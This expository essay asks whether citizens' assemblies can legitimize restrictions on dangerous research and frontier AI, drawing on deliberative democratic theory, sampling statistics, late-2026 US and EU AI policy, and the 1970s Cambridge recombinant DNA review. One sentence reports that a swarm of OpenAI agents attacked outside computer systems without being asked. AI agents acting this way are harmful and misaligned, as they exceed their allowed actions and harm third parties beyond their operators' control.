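# Can public deliberation legitimize restrictions on dangerous knowledge and AI capabilities?

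## What is being restricted, and what a mini-public is

Some research and technologies could cause catastrophic harm. A laboratory might work out how to make a virus spread more easily, or a company might train an AI model that can break into computer networks without human help. Governments, companies and scientific bodies sometimes restrict such work before it has hurt anyone. These restrictions can also prevent benefits, because the same virus research may lead to a vaccine and the same model may find security holes in time to fix them. Deciding how much benefit to give up for safety is only partly a technical matter, which is one reason public bodies have put some of these decisions to mini-publics. A mini-public is a small group of citizens, chosen to resemble the population, who learn about an issue, discuss it and give a judgement. Whether such a group can make a restriction legitimate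 depends a good deal on what the restriction covers and who would otherwise decide.

### Objects and tools of restriction

A capability restriction is a rule that stops or limits the building, training, release or use of a technology because of what it could do. Other restrictions apply to dangerous knowledge, meaning findings or methods whose spread could enable serious harm. These stop researchers from doing an experiment or from publishing it. Publication can create an information hazard, a risk that arises from the spread of true information.

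A rule against doing the research prevents everyone from learning the result, including people who would have used it for defence. Defenders do act on such results. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the US National Security Agency urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptographic standards after new disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. A rule against publishing lets a few people learn the result and relies on them to keep it secret. Outsiders can hardly tell whether such a rule is too strict or too loose, because the evidence is secret.

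Building an AI model is similarly distinct from releasing it. A company can train a model and use it heavily in-house without ever selling it, and a rule about release would not cover this. Timing also matters, because a government can later lift a pause on training, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

One tool for restriction is a ban, which has no end date. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed to make the most advanced AI illegal. A moratorium is similar but has an expiry date or a condition attached, like the pause on training large models requested in a 2023 open letter. Under a licence, the activity is lawful only with prior approval. The MONITOR Act, a Senate bill, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A mandatory slowdown leaves the activity lawful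 but limits its rate. The SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft, would let a federal agency hold companies to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on what goes into developing them. Finally, researchers or their funders can withhold publication, in whole or in part.

People who support one of these tools may reject another. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower progress but added that this did not mean halting model training (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Two months later, he described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", while asking for legal speed limits (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). So a citizens' panel that votes for "slowing down" has endorsed very little until somebody specifies which activity the limit applies to and how strict it is.

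### Who decides about frontier AI in late 2026

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Until mid-2026, the American companies that build most of these models decided who could use them. In July, CNBC reported that the US administration had begun to choose which companies and other bodies got access (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The report relied on two unnamed people, and a White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases. In August, the administration finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the result a de facto licensing system and noted that outsiders could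 not even establish which models it covered. On this evidence, the United States probably already has something close to a licensing system, under unpublished rules.

Then the companies' leaders asked for a slower pace. Amodei's essay appeared on 12 September, and within nine hours Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed its general direction. Amodei wanted to slow down because AI had begun to speed up development of the next generation of AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. He also argued that slowing down would leave more time for public deliberation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that his argument left open whether the industry should police itself at all, and observed that Amodei's company was currently winning the race.

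Even if one trusts the executives, they cannot simply agree to slow down. Some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult without government support, as Amodei acknowledged. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026), which calls for a global citizens' assembly to take up the question, compares the situation to a stag hunt. In this game, every hunter would rather share a stag than catch a hare alone, but the stag escapes if even one hunter leaves, so a hunter who doubts the others goes after the hare. Each company might likewise prefer a joint slowdown but race anyway because it cannot be sure its rivals will hold back. The same goes for the US and Chinese governments.

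The US administration rejected a slowdown. "Whoever wins AI, wins," President Donald Trump told reporters (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). Trump instead obtained a one-page accord, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI signed on 29 September. It provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described it as formalizing self-regulation. In December the signatories agreed that each company would form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December, and have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that the pledges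 remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

Congress could replace all this with law but has not. In September, Stanciuc (2026) found three proposals in the Senate and no timetable for a vote on any of them (*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). By early December there were three other, more detailed proposals, the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues judged the SAFE AI Act the strongest, but it has only one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Licensing is an old proposal for this field. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, OpenAI once openly advocated it, before policymakers settled on the milder requirement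 that companies publish safety frameworks.

The European Commission already has binding powers over general-purpose AI models. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate them under the EU's AI Act, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026).

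### How a mini-public works

Suppose a parliament wants a judgement on whether companies should need a licence to release a frontier model. It commissions an organizer, usually a non-profit or a research institute, and sets a budget and a timetable. If it is serious about the process, it also promises what it will do with the result.

Next, the parliament and the organizer write the question. This step usually gets too little scrutiny. A legislator can use the answer to "Should companies need a licence?", but "What principles should guide AI?" is likely to produce a list that nobody could object to. Wording also affects opinion. In September 2026, 77% of Americans in a Quinnipiac University poll said that AI companies should stop or slow down, compared with 55% in a CBS News poll that month. Quinnipiac's question included the phrase "until their safety can be evaluated", and the difference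 in wording presumably explains some of the gap.

Organizers choose the members by lottery, a method called sortition, which normally has two stages. They might post invitations to 10,000 randomly chosen addresses and hear back from 500 people who are willing to come. A computer then draws 100 of those people, adjusting the draw so that the group matches the population on age, sex, education and similar traits. Organizers often pay members for their time, because otherwise people with little money or with children to look after tend to stay away.

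The members then read a briefing. In a careful process, an advisory group with opposing views has checked it for balance. The members also hear and question expert witnesses and advocates. They do most of the work at small tables, where a trained facilitator makes sure that quiet members speak and talkative ones don't take over. Towards the end, they draft recommendations and vote on them, or agree on a report. The parliament may then respond officially, accepting some proposals and rejecting others, ideally with reasons. It may also do nothing, since the great majority of mini-publics only advise. A mini-public's uptake is what the authorities do with its conclusions.

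Mini-publics are no longer unusual. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, a manual from a non-profit that promotes citizens' assemblies, cites an OECD database with 733 such processes between 1986 and October 2023. The manual also warns that the names vary with size and country, so one organizer's "jury" may be another's "panel" or "council". What the participants did is therefore a better guide to the kind of process than its name.

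| Format | Who takes part | What they do | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | Roughly 40 to 150 people, chosen by lottery | Learn and deliberate over several days, often spread across months | Written recommendations, usually with votes |
| Citizens' jury | Usually 12 to 30 people | Hear witnesses and answer a set question | A verdict with reasons |
| Deliberative poll | A random sample, often several hundred people | Fill in a survey, receive a briefing, discuss, fill in the survey again | Individual opinions before and after |
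| Public dialogue | Citizens whom a contractor recruits to fit a profile | Meet specialists in a series of workshops | The organizer's report of their views, usually without a vote |
| Open consultation | Anyone who chooses to respond | Send in comments | A pile of submissions |

A deliberative poll measures how participants' opinions change and does not require them to agree. If there is a control group that did not deliberate, researchers can separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of that week's news. A public dialogue gives a richer picture of how people reason, but the report's writers choose which remarks to include. An open consultation is not a mini-public, because the respondents select themselves, and neither is outreach to organized groups. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the administration's new AI task force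 will approach consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. That may produce good advice, but the participants are not chosen by lottery, and there is no particular reason to expect them to resemble the country.

### What a small sample can show

If a share *p* of a random sample of *n* people votes yes, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a 60% to 40% vote, this is about 0.96/√*n*.

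| Members | Margin on a 60–40 vote | Range for the population |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 10 points | 50% to 70% |
| 40 | about 15 points | 45% to 75% |
| 21 | about 21 points | 39% to 81% |

A clear win in an assembly of 100 is therefore only just distinguishable from an even split in the country, and the same result in a jury of 21 is consistent with a wide range of national opinion. By this formula, the jury would have to divide at least 15 to 6 to exclude an even split. An exact calculation, which is better for a group this small, requires 16 to 5. For comparison, the Quinnipiac poll had 1,202 respondents and a published margin of 3.5 points. Small groups can also miss minorities. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a simple lottery for 21 seats will select none of its members about one time in three.

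These margins assume that everyone who is invited accepts, but many people decline. Suppose the country is evenly split on licensing, but supporters are twice as likely as opponents to accept. The 500 volunteers will then include about 333 supporters and 167 opponents, and a draw of 100 will come out around 67 to 33 before anyone has heard a witness. Matching the group on age, sex and education corrects this only to the extent that those traits explain who volunteers. Enlarging the assembly does not reduce the skew. Some organizers therefore ask volunteers about their attitudes and match on those as well.

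The formula also treats the final votes as independent, but they are not, because by the last day the members have heard the same witnesses and spent days listening to one another. At best, the vote estimates what the public would think after going through the same process, not what it thinks now. A second assembly with other witnesses might have decided differently.

Mini-publics can still be useful. People don't treat a criminal jury's verdict as an estimate of public opinion, and its authority rests on the procedure and on the attention the jurors gave to the evidence. But a vote of 13 to 8 does not justify an organizer's announcement that "the public" wants a ban.

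### Two senses of legitimacy

Normative legitimacy concerns whether a decision-maker has the right to decide and whether those affected have reason to comply. Perceived legitimacy concerns whether people regard a decision as rightful and are willing to accept it. The two often go together, but a decision can have one without the other. In 1954 the US Supreme Court ruled that racially segregated public schools were unconstitutional. Much of the white South regarded the ruling as a usurpation, and in 1956 about a hundred members of Congress signed a declaration denouncing it as an abuse of judicial power. The ruling had very low perceived legitimacy among those people, but few would now conclude that the Court had no right to decide the case or that the school boards had no reason to comply.

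The public might also wrongly accept an assembly's outcome, for example if an AI company paid for the assembly on licensing and secretly picked the witnesses. The popularity of citizens' assemblies is therefore weak evidence that their decisions are legitimate. DemocracyNext cites a 2020 Pew Research Center survey in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, in which an average of 77% of respondents thought it important for governments to create citizens' assemblies. This shows perceived legitimacy only in a general sense, since most respondents had probably never had to live with an assembly's decision. Surveys and experiments can measure how far the public accepts assemblies, but it takes an argument to show that a few dozen people chosen by lottery have any right to restrict what everyone else may research or build, and political theorists disagree about whether there is a good one.

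## Arguments that deliberation does or does not confer the right to restrict

Suppose a parliament is considering a ban on experiments that make bird flu viruses spread more easily between mammals. It convenes a citizens' assembly of 100 people, who spend six weekends hearing virologists, vaccine developers and biosecurity specialists, and then vote 65 to 35 for a ban with criminal penalties. A virologist who has worked on these experiments for ten years thinks they will help vaccine makers prepare for the next pandemic. She must now stop or risk prison. Does the vote give her any reason to comply besides the penalty?

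Hardly any political theorist objects to an assembly that only advises. Theorists disagree about whether the assembly could have the right to impose the ban itself, and about how much its advice adds to parliament's authority.

### Reasoned agreement among equals

The political theorist Bernard Manin argued in *On Legitimacy and Political Deliberation* (1987) that people largely form their preferences while they argue. This contradicts an old view of democracy, in which citizens have settled preferences and the state only has to count them. For Manin, a law is legitimate because it results from deliberation in which everyone could take part, not because it matches what individuals wanted beforehand. The philosopher Joshua Cohen set a stricter test in *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989), under which an outcome is legitimate if and only if it could be the object of "free and reasoned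 agreement among equals". In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), Jürgen Habermas likewise asked whether everyone a norm might affect could accept it in a rational discussion.

Supporters of mini-publics can apply this to the flu ban as follows:

1. The ban coerces people who are the political equals of its supporters, so the supporters owe them reasons.
2. The ban is legitimate only if free and equal people could agree to it after considering those reasons.
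3. The assembly's members were free, equal and well informed, and they supported the ban.
4. The ban is therefore legitimate.

The third premise is the weak one. Manin, Cohen and Habermas had all citizens in mind, and 100 people can at best represent them. Of those 100, 35 still disagreed after hearing the same evidence. Cohen expected disagreement and allowed a majority vote when consensus fails, provided the voters have been looking for reasons that could persuade everyone.

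A lot therefore depends on why the 65 voted yes, and a larger majority would not improve their reasons. If they thought that a leak would kill more people than an earlier vaccine would save, the virologist can check their estimates and argue back. If they voted out of disgust at tampering with nature, they have offered her little that she has reason to accept.

According to Crooked Timber's *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009), Cohen holds that deliberation requires free expression and that the parties must not be able to escape the result. His example is a firm that can move its investment elsewhere at almost no cost, and so has little reason to deliberate seriously about labour standards. The same is true of a flu laboratory that can relocate to a more permissive country, or an AI company that can train its models abroad.

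### The informed public and its representatives

James Fishkin, the Stanford political scientist who devised the deliberative poll, argues that most people have never thought about questions like this one. They have little incentive to, since one vote among millions changes nothing. An ordinary poll therefore mostly records impressions of headlines. Fishkin argues that a random sample that has read balanced material and questioned experts shows what the whole public would think if it did the same. If governments follow public opinion at all, he argues, they should follow this informed version. In a 2011 deliberative poll in Japan, support for moving to privately invested pensions fell from 69% to 29% after participants considered who would bear the risk. Fishkin compares the first figure to a jury's vote before a trial, which nobody would use to convict, and the second to its vote afterward.

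Suppose that support for the flu ban likewise rose from 40% to 65%. If the sample and the briefing were good, 65% is the better guide to considered opinion, but it does not show that the public has consented to the ban. Similarly, a surgeon must ask for a patient's consent even if the patient, once well informed, would probably agree to the operation. Fishkin's argument gives parliament a reason to take the result seriously, but a further premise is needed to justify letting the assembly bind anyone.

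In *Open Democracy* (2020), Hélène Landemore argues that elections favour people who are rich, well connected or good at campaigning. She considers a body democratically representative when every citizen has an equal chance to sit in it, a standard that a lottery meets and a parliament mostly doesn't. The Nation's *Can “Lottocracy” Save Democracy From Itself?* lists the principles on which she would build a political system: participation rights, deliberation, majority rule, democratic representation and transparency. Landemore thinks a representative body is legitimate only if a majority has also authorized the arrangement, for instance in a referendum.

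In the flu case, the members chosen by lottery have no donors in the biotech industry and can't be voted out over a newspaper story about killer viruses, but this also means voters can't remove them if they turn out to be wrong. Jane Mansbridge, who introduced a symposium on Landemore's book, reports two other doubts. Peter Stone thinks that citizens' assemblies fall short of popular sovereignty. Christopher Achen warns that volunteers may skew the sample and that some members may then dominate the discussion.

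Paolo Spada and a co-author go further in an article that DemocracySpot's *New publication* summarizes. They say assemblies cannot live up to claims of representativeness, and would instead base an assembly's legitimacy on including people and preventing organized minorities from dominating. If they are right, Fishkin's inference from the sample to the public fails too. An assembly might still be worth having because it could include a poultry worker, who is more exposed to bird flu than anyone in parliament.

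### Well-ordered science

In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher called science well ordered when its agenda, its methods and the uses of its results match what ideal deliberators would choose. These deliberators represent the different outlooks in a society. They begin with their own wishes, then learn from experts what each line of research might yield and from one another who would gain or suffer. Kitcher called the resulting preferences "tutored preferences".

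He argues that scientists know what is feasible and how likely it is to work, but that this gives them no special standing to say what is worth knowing or what risks are worth running. He concludes that informed citizens should decide the aims and moral limits of research. For example, virologists would estimate the chance that a modified virus escapes and the chance that the experiments speed up a vaccine, and citizens would decide whether the chance of a faster vaccine justifies the risk of escape.

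This argument is strong when applied to public money. Nobody has a right to a grant, so an informed public can decline to pay for flu experiments without much further justification. But a criminal ban also stops privately funded researchers, and the right to set a common agenda doesn't obviously extend that far. Kitcher's standard is also hypothetical, since a funding agency can meet it by arriving at the right agenda even if no citizens have met. In *Science in a Democratic Society* (2011), though, he suggested taking small groups of citizens behind the scenes of research so that they could report to everyone else.

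### Blind deference

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, has made the most sustained case against letting mini-publics decide. In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (2017), she writes that mini-publics appeal to people both as a mirror of the public and as a filter that turns raw opinion into considered judgement. She argues that nobody can use both grounds at once to justify mini-publics' power.

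If the assembly's right to restrict research comes from its informed judgment (the filter), there is no reason to insist on a random sample. A panel of biosafety experts might judge flu experiments better, and so might a panel that includes foreigners or a jury screened for bias. If the right comes from the assembly's resemblance to the public (the mirror), learning about virology undermined it, because the assembly stopped resembling the public as it learned. For example, a member who opposed the ban on the first weekend and supports it on the sixth no longer represents a neighbour who still opposes it.

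Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, defines the kind of deference she objects to. A person defers blindly when she has no reason to expect the decision-maker to choose as she herself would, given her own values and the relevant information. Ignorance of the subject is harmless on this definition. A voter who knows nothing about viruses can sensibly follow a party or a charity that shares her outlook. But a good sample contains people of every outlook, and this leads to the following argument:

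1. People govern themselves only if they can come to endorse the laws that bind them, in light of their own values.
2. On a contested question, an outsider has no more reason to identify with the assembly's majority than with its minority.
3. If she accepts the ban simply because the majority voted for it, she defers blindly.
4. A ban that rests on the vote alone is therefore not an act of self-government.

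Lafont illustrates the first premise with the editing of human embryos. Someone who hears that a majority would legalize it doesn't know whether the majority considers it harmless, risky but worthwhile, or permissible because utilitarianism is true. Each reason would commit her to different views on other matters, so she can obey the decision but cannot make it her own. Similarly, the 65 in the flu vote may have feared a leak, terrorists copying the method, or a waste of money. Unless they say which, even the officials who enforce the ban can't tell whether it should extend to other viruses.

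The second premise seems too strong. If the assembly resembles the public, an outsider who has no idea how she differs from the average would have about a 65% chance of siding with the majority if she went through the same process. Lafont concedes something close to this in her reply to Robert Goodin, a political theorist who defends deference that people choose on reflection. She agrees that a citizen isn't deferring blindly if she follows majorities because this gives her own values the best chance of becoming law. But she adds that people are likely to care less about how often they win than about what is at stake when they lose. This fits the virologist, who already knows her own view and has lost ten years' work. The objection is therefore weak for citizens with no particular stake and much stronger for the people a restriction harms most.

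Lafont also doubts that decisions made without the public would last. The philosopher Philip Pettit proposed that a commission that partly represents ordinary people should oversee criminal sentencing, because politicians can win votes by demanding harsher sentences after a horrific crime. Lafont replies that this would leave the rest of the public as easy to manipulate as before. She argues that European politicians can't bring back the death penalty because most Europeans have settled their view of it. A ban on flu research would be tested in the next pandemic, when people might ask why no vaccine was ready.

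### Authorization and the tendency to be right

Nobody chose the assembly's members, and some critics think this alone disqualifies them. In *The Principles of Representative Government* (1997), Manin explained why the founders of modern republics adopted elections although they knew that Athens had filled most offices by lot. They believed that authority over free people must rest on consent, which people can express by voting but not through a lottery. On this view, the 100 members have no more right to ban the experiments than any other 100 unelected people.

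The usual reply is that people can authorize the lottery itself, just as elected legislators have given unelected jurors the power to convict. The comparison is imperfect, since jurors apply an existing law to one defendant, while the assembly would make law for everyone. Lafont adds that authorization alone is not enough for democracy, because citizens who hand every decision to a dictator do not live in one, even if they can later take the power back. But an assembly with one question and a closing date has far less power than a dictator, and a vote in parliament to set it up seems a reasonable answer to the complaint about consent. That vote does not make the members accountable, because voters cannot punish them for a bad ban after the assembly ends.

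In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund, a philosopher at Brown University, argues that democratic decisions have authority partly because the procedure behind them tends to reach correct answers. Authorization cannot provide this tendency, and neither can fairness alone, since a coin toss is also fair. The procedure must do better than chance, and better than any alternative that people could justify to all reasonable points of view. Under this view, which Estlund calls epistemic proceduralism, the duty to obey holds even when a particular decision is mistaken, so the virologist can think the ban wrong and still have reason to comply. Estlund does not endorse rule by experts. Virologists know more about flu, but reasonable people can dispute who counts as an expert and whether an expert's career biases her.

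The jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician, could help meet Estlund's demand if members of an assembly voted independently and were each more likely to be right than wrong. If 101 people vote independently, the majority will be right about 84% of the time when each has a 55% chance of being right, but only about 16% of the time when each has a 45% chance. The votes in an assembly are not independent, and one misleading briefing could push most members below 50%. Estlund does not rely on the theorem.

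Direct evidence of an assembly's reliability is hard to get, because pandemics are rare and nobody can observe the ones that a ban prevented. The case for its competence has to rest on weaker signs, such as whether the members understood the evidence and noticed when a witness overclaimed.

### Advice, referendums and parliaments

Lafont would keep mini-publics, but she wants them to provoke public debate instead of replacing it. She distinguishes their uses by comparing the mini-public's view with public opinion and with existing policy.

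| Use | When it applies | How it might work for flu research |
|---|---|---|
| Contestatory | The mini-public disagrees with majority opinion | Most people oppose a ban but the assembly supports one, and campaigners use the result to make the public look again |
| Vigilant | The mini-public agrees with majority opinion, but policy differs | Both want a ban, so ministers can no longer say that the public doesn't understand the issue |
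| Anticipatory | The public has no opinion | Few people have heard of the experiments, so the assembly identifies what everyone should know before parliament acts |

The anticipatory use probably fits dangerous research best, because scientists often develop a technique before the public has heard of it. Lafont's example is gene editing.

A referendum on the assembly's proposal would give the ban a clear mandate. But most voters will not have followed the six weekends, and Lafont notes that they would be deciding on uninformed opinion, which cancels the gain from holding an assembly. The political theorists Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren suggest that voters without an opinion could trust the recommendation. Lafont objects that this would exaggerate support for the measure, which might pass with 80% of the vote instead of 65%, and leave its opponents facing a partly illusory mandate.

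Parliament offers a simpler link. In reply to Lafont, *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (Equality by Lot, 2024) proposes pairing a chamber chosen by lottery with an elected house, so that the public can scrutinize a bill before it becomes law. The virologist then at least knows which representatives to vote against. Under this arrangement, the right to restrict comes largely from the elected house. The lottery chamber contributes reasons and some evidence that informed people accept them. Most advisory assemblies may be able to claim no more than that.

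Lafont allows for mini-publics with real power inside institutions that, for good reasons, do not answer directly to voters, such as courts. Adding one there might make the system neither more nor less democratic. A biosafety agency that licenses experiments is arguably such an institution. If so, a panel chosen by lottery within the agency would be easier to defend than one that takes over from parliament.

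### Freedom of inquiry

The discussion so far has assumed that a majority may decide on the ban. Lafont holds that majority support does not make a decision legitimate if it touches fundamental rights, and that people must be able to contest such decisions on their merits. If the virologist has a fundamental right to do her research, a vote of 99 to 1 for the ban would not settle the matter.

Germany's constitution and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantee freedom of research, and states that have joined the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights undertake to respect it. This freedom does not cover every experiment, since governments already require safety measures in laboratories and consent from human subjects.

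Publishing is a form of speech, so a ban on publishing the results of the flu experiments is harder to reconcile with free speech rights than a ban on performing them. In 1979, a US federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case months later, after a newspaper had published similar material. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a US appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, and companies that publish AI models might claim the same protection.

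In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill defended free discussion because suppressing an opinion deprives people of the chance to correct their errors. He also allowed society to restrain people from harming others. Kitcher used this exception to argue that there is no absolute right to free inquiry. He thought scientists could have a duty not to pursue studies likely to deepen prejudice against disadvantaged groups. Yet he opposed enforcing this duty by law, because a ban would make people suspect that the authorities were hiding an unwelcome truth. This objection is weaker for flu research, since a pandemic would be far worse than public suspicion.

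Deliberative theorists have their own reasons to be careful about such restrictions. Cohen treats free expression as a precondition of deliberation because participants otherwise lack relevant information. If one assembly bans publication, a later one may not have the evidence to judge whether the ban is still wise. Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson's *What Deliberative Democracy Means* also requires reasons to be public and accessible, which is hard to reconcile with secret findings. Both concerns favour restrictions that expire unless renewed.

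An assembly could still help a court. Judges in many countries ask whether a milder restriction would work and whether the benefit outweighs the burden on the right being restricted, and the second question is partly about values. Lafont suggests that campaign groups could submit a mini-public's conclusions to the US Supreme Court as evidence of considered opinion. She would not let those conclusions settle the case, since an informed majority may still be hostile to an unpopular minority.

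### Risks that cross borders

A modified flu virus that escaped would spread beyond the country that had allowed the experiment. According to the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. If the country has 10 million people, more than 99.8% of the world's population could not sit in its assembly. Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) argues that nobody can say whom a decision will affect before knowing which options are available and which one will win, so the safe course is to include everyone it might possibly affect. Giving the whole world a vote seems absurd for most policies, but a pandemic virus, or an AI model that anyone can download, puts people everywhere at risk.

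Lafont distinguishes this from the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to everyone a law binds. She thinks both are correct but serve different purposes. Justice requires people to set fair rules for their dealings with everyone they cannot avoid affecting, and democracy requires that those bound by the rules can see themselves as the rules' authors.

If so, a national body may have a better claim to restrict dangerous research than to permit it. The flu ban binds only domestic laboratories, most of whose staff can vote, while permission exposes billions of foreigners to a risk they had no chance to reject. The ban may also deprive those foreigners of a vaccine. This weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it, because endangering strangers is usually worse than failing to help them.

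A global assembly would include more of these people. Dryzek and colleagues (2020), in *Global citizen deliberation on genome editing*, proposed one with at least 100 members, who would meet for a week or more and might first ask whether genome editing needs global principles at all. They argue that elected representatives cannot legitimize global rules because no one is elected at that level. They also worry about "ethics dumping", in which researchers move work that is forbidden in one country to another with little capacity to regulate it. The assembly's report would have no standing in international law, but they hope it would influence governments and bodies such as the World Health Organization.

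The representation would be thin. In a simple lottery among 8.2 billion people, about 35 of the 100 seats would go to China and India on average, and a country of 10 million would have no member nearly nine times out of ten. The global assembly on frontier AI that Landemore and Audrey Tang want would have the same problem. No world electorate could authorize such a body or vote out a government that ignored it. The best argument for it is probably that, as Dryzek and colleagues observe, non-governmental organizations from wealthy countries dominate existing international consultations.

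### Conditions for a legitimate restriction

No single theorist accepts all of the following conditions, and Landemore would let a properly authorized chamber chosen by lottery legislate. But if a restriction met them all, its defenders could answer most of the objections.

- Everyone in the population has a fair chance of selection, and neither keen volunteers nor confident speakers dominate the group.
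- The members hear balanced evidence, including from the people whose work would stop, and they can reject the organizers' framing of the question.
- They publish their reasons along with the vote, in enough detail for an outsider to test them against her own values.
- There is some evidence that the process handles the question better than the available alternatives.
- A parliament or a referendum authorized the process in advance and defined its task.
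- An institution that voters can hold to account makes the final decision and explains it.
- The restriction is no wider than the danger requires, and limits on publication have a stronger justification than limits on experiments.
- Researchers can challenge the restriction in court, and new evidence can reopen it.
- People abroad who bear the risk have a voice in the decision, or at least receive a justification for it.
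- Those whom the restriction binds cannot easily move the work elsewhere.

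## Early cases: recombinant DNA in Cambridge and genetically modified crops in Britain

Public bodies brought lay people into decisions about risky technology long before citizens' assemblies became common. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked nine residents whether a new kind of genetic experiment at Harvard and MIT would endanger public health. In 2003 the British government invited the public to discuss whether farmers should grow genetically modified (GM) crops. Neither process chose participants by lottery, but in both cases the authorities had yet to decide.

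### Scientists set their own limits at Asilomar

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to those of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts that the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object. Laboratories often worked with *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and Pollack worried that one of the agents then in use might cause cancer in people.

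By 1974 enough molecular biologists shared such worries that they voluntarily stopped some experiments. About 150 of them met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to resume work with stricter safeguards for experiments with greater suspected hazards, and ruled out a few experiments for the time being.

The scientists accepted these limits voluntarily, even though the limits slowed their work in a very competitive field. But they also chose what to discuss, and the historian Scheffler (2025) notes in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that they discussed how the research should proceed, not whether it should. According to the American Scientific Affiliation, Senator Edward Kennedy called their deliberations "commendable but inadequate" because scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. This criticism holds even if the scientists judged the danger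 correctly, since an escaped organism could also have infected technicians and neighbours, who had no say.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of this research, turned the Asilomar approach into guidelines. The guidelines ranked laboratories by physical containment, from P1 (least restrictive) to P4 (most restrictive). They also relied on biological containment, the use of strains unlikely to survive outside the laboratory or spread to people.

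### Nine residents of Cambridge

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory for recombinant DNA research. Its newspaper notice of a public meeting mentioned renovations and work on viruses and plasmids, but not recombinant DNA. Several Harvard biologists objected that the plan was unsafe, and in June 1976 the *Boston Phoenix* put "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover. Cambridge's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard, called public hearings. He asked why the university should do this research in one of the most densely populated cities in the country. According to a film transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), he also told the scientists to explain their abbreviations because most people in the room were lay people.

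The city council then voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists who had criticized Asilomar, said in its *Current Opinion* that the moratorium covered only P3 and P4 experiments, while Scheffler says it covered all recombinant DNA work. The narrower description is probably right, since the city then asked its review board about P3 research.

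James Sullivan, the city manager, chose the members of the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. Writing for the City of Cambridge (1976), he explained that he had considered mixing supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but thought the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also rejected a panel of scientists. He argued that the city faced the issue because scientists disagreed about the hazards, and that it would be very hard to find knowledgeable scientists without preconceived views. He therefore approached residents "from different walks of life".

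According to Cramer's *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel*, the board's members included two doctors, a public health nurse, a nun on a hospital's staff, a structural engineer and two former city councillors. Another member was Sheldon Krimsky, a policy researcher at Tufts University, whom Scheffler places close to Science for the People. The board was fairly varied, but it probably had far more health workers and former politicians than a lottery would have produced. Sullivan made a good case against an expert panel, but he alone chose the board's members, so residents who distrusted him had reason to distrust the board too.

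The board's narrow task was to consider whether P3 research in Cambridge might harm public health in the city, and to advise the health commissioner. It could hire consultants and request reports and laboratory plans from the universities. According to Cambridge Day, Sullivan gave the board two months, but it took about four, meeting twice a week and hearing both sides as a jury would. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that the board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, then deliberated for 25 hours. The council extended the moratorium while it waited.

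The members unanimously recommended that P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra precautions. The most important was that every P3 experiment should use a host of at least EK2 grade, meaning a weakened *E. coli* that rarely survives outside the laboratory. This idea came from a University of Michigan study. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who was more favourable to the research, thought these rules would be safe enough even for P4 experiments. Daniel Hayes, the board's chair and a former mayor, replied that some P4 experiments might later be downgraded to P3 laboratories, and that the precaution would cause researchers little trouble.

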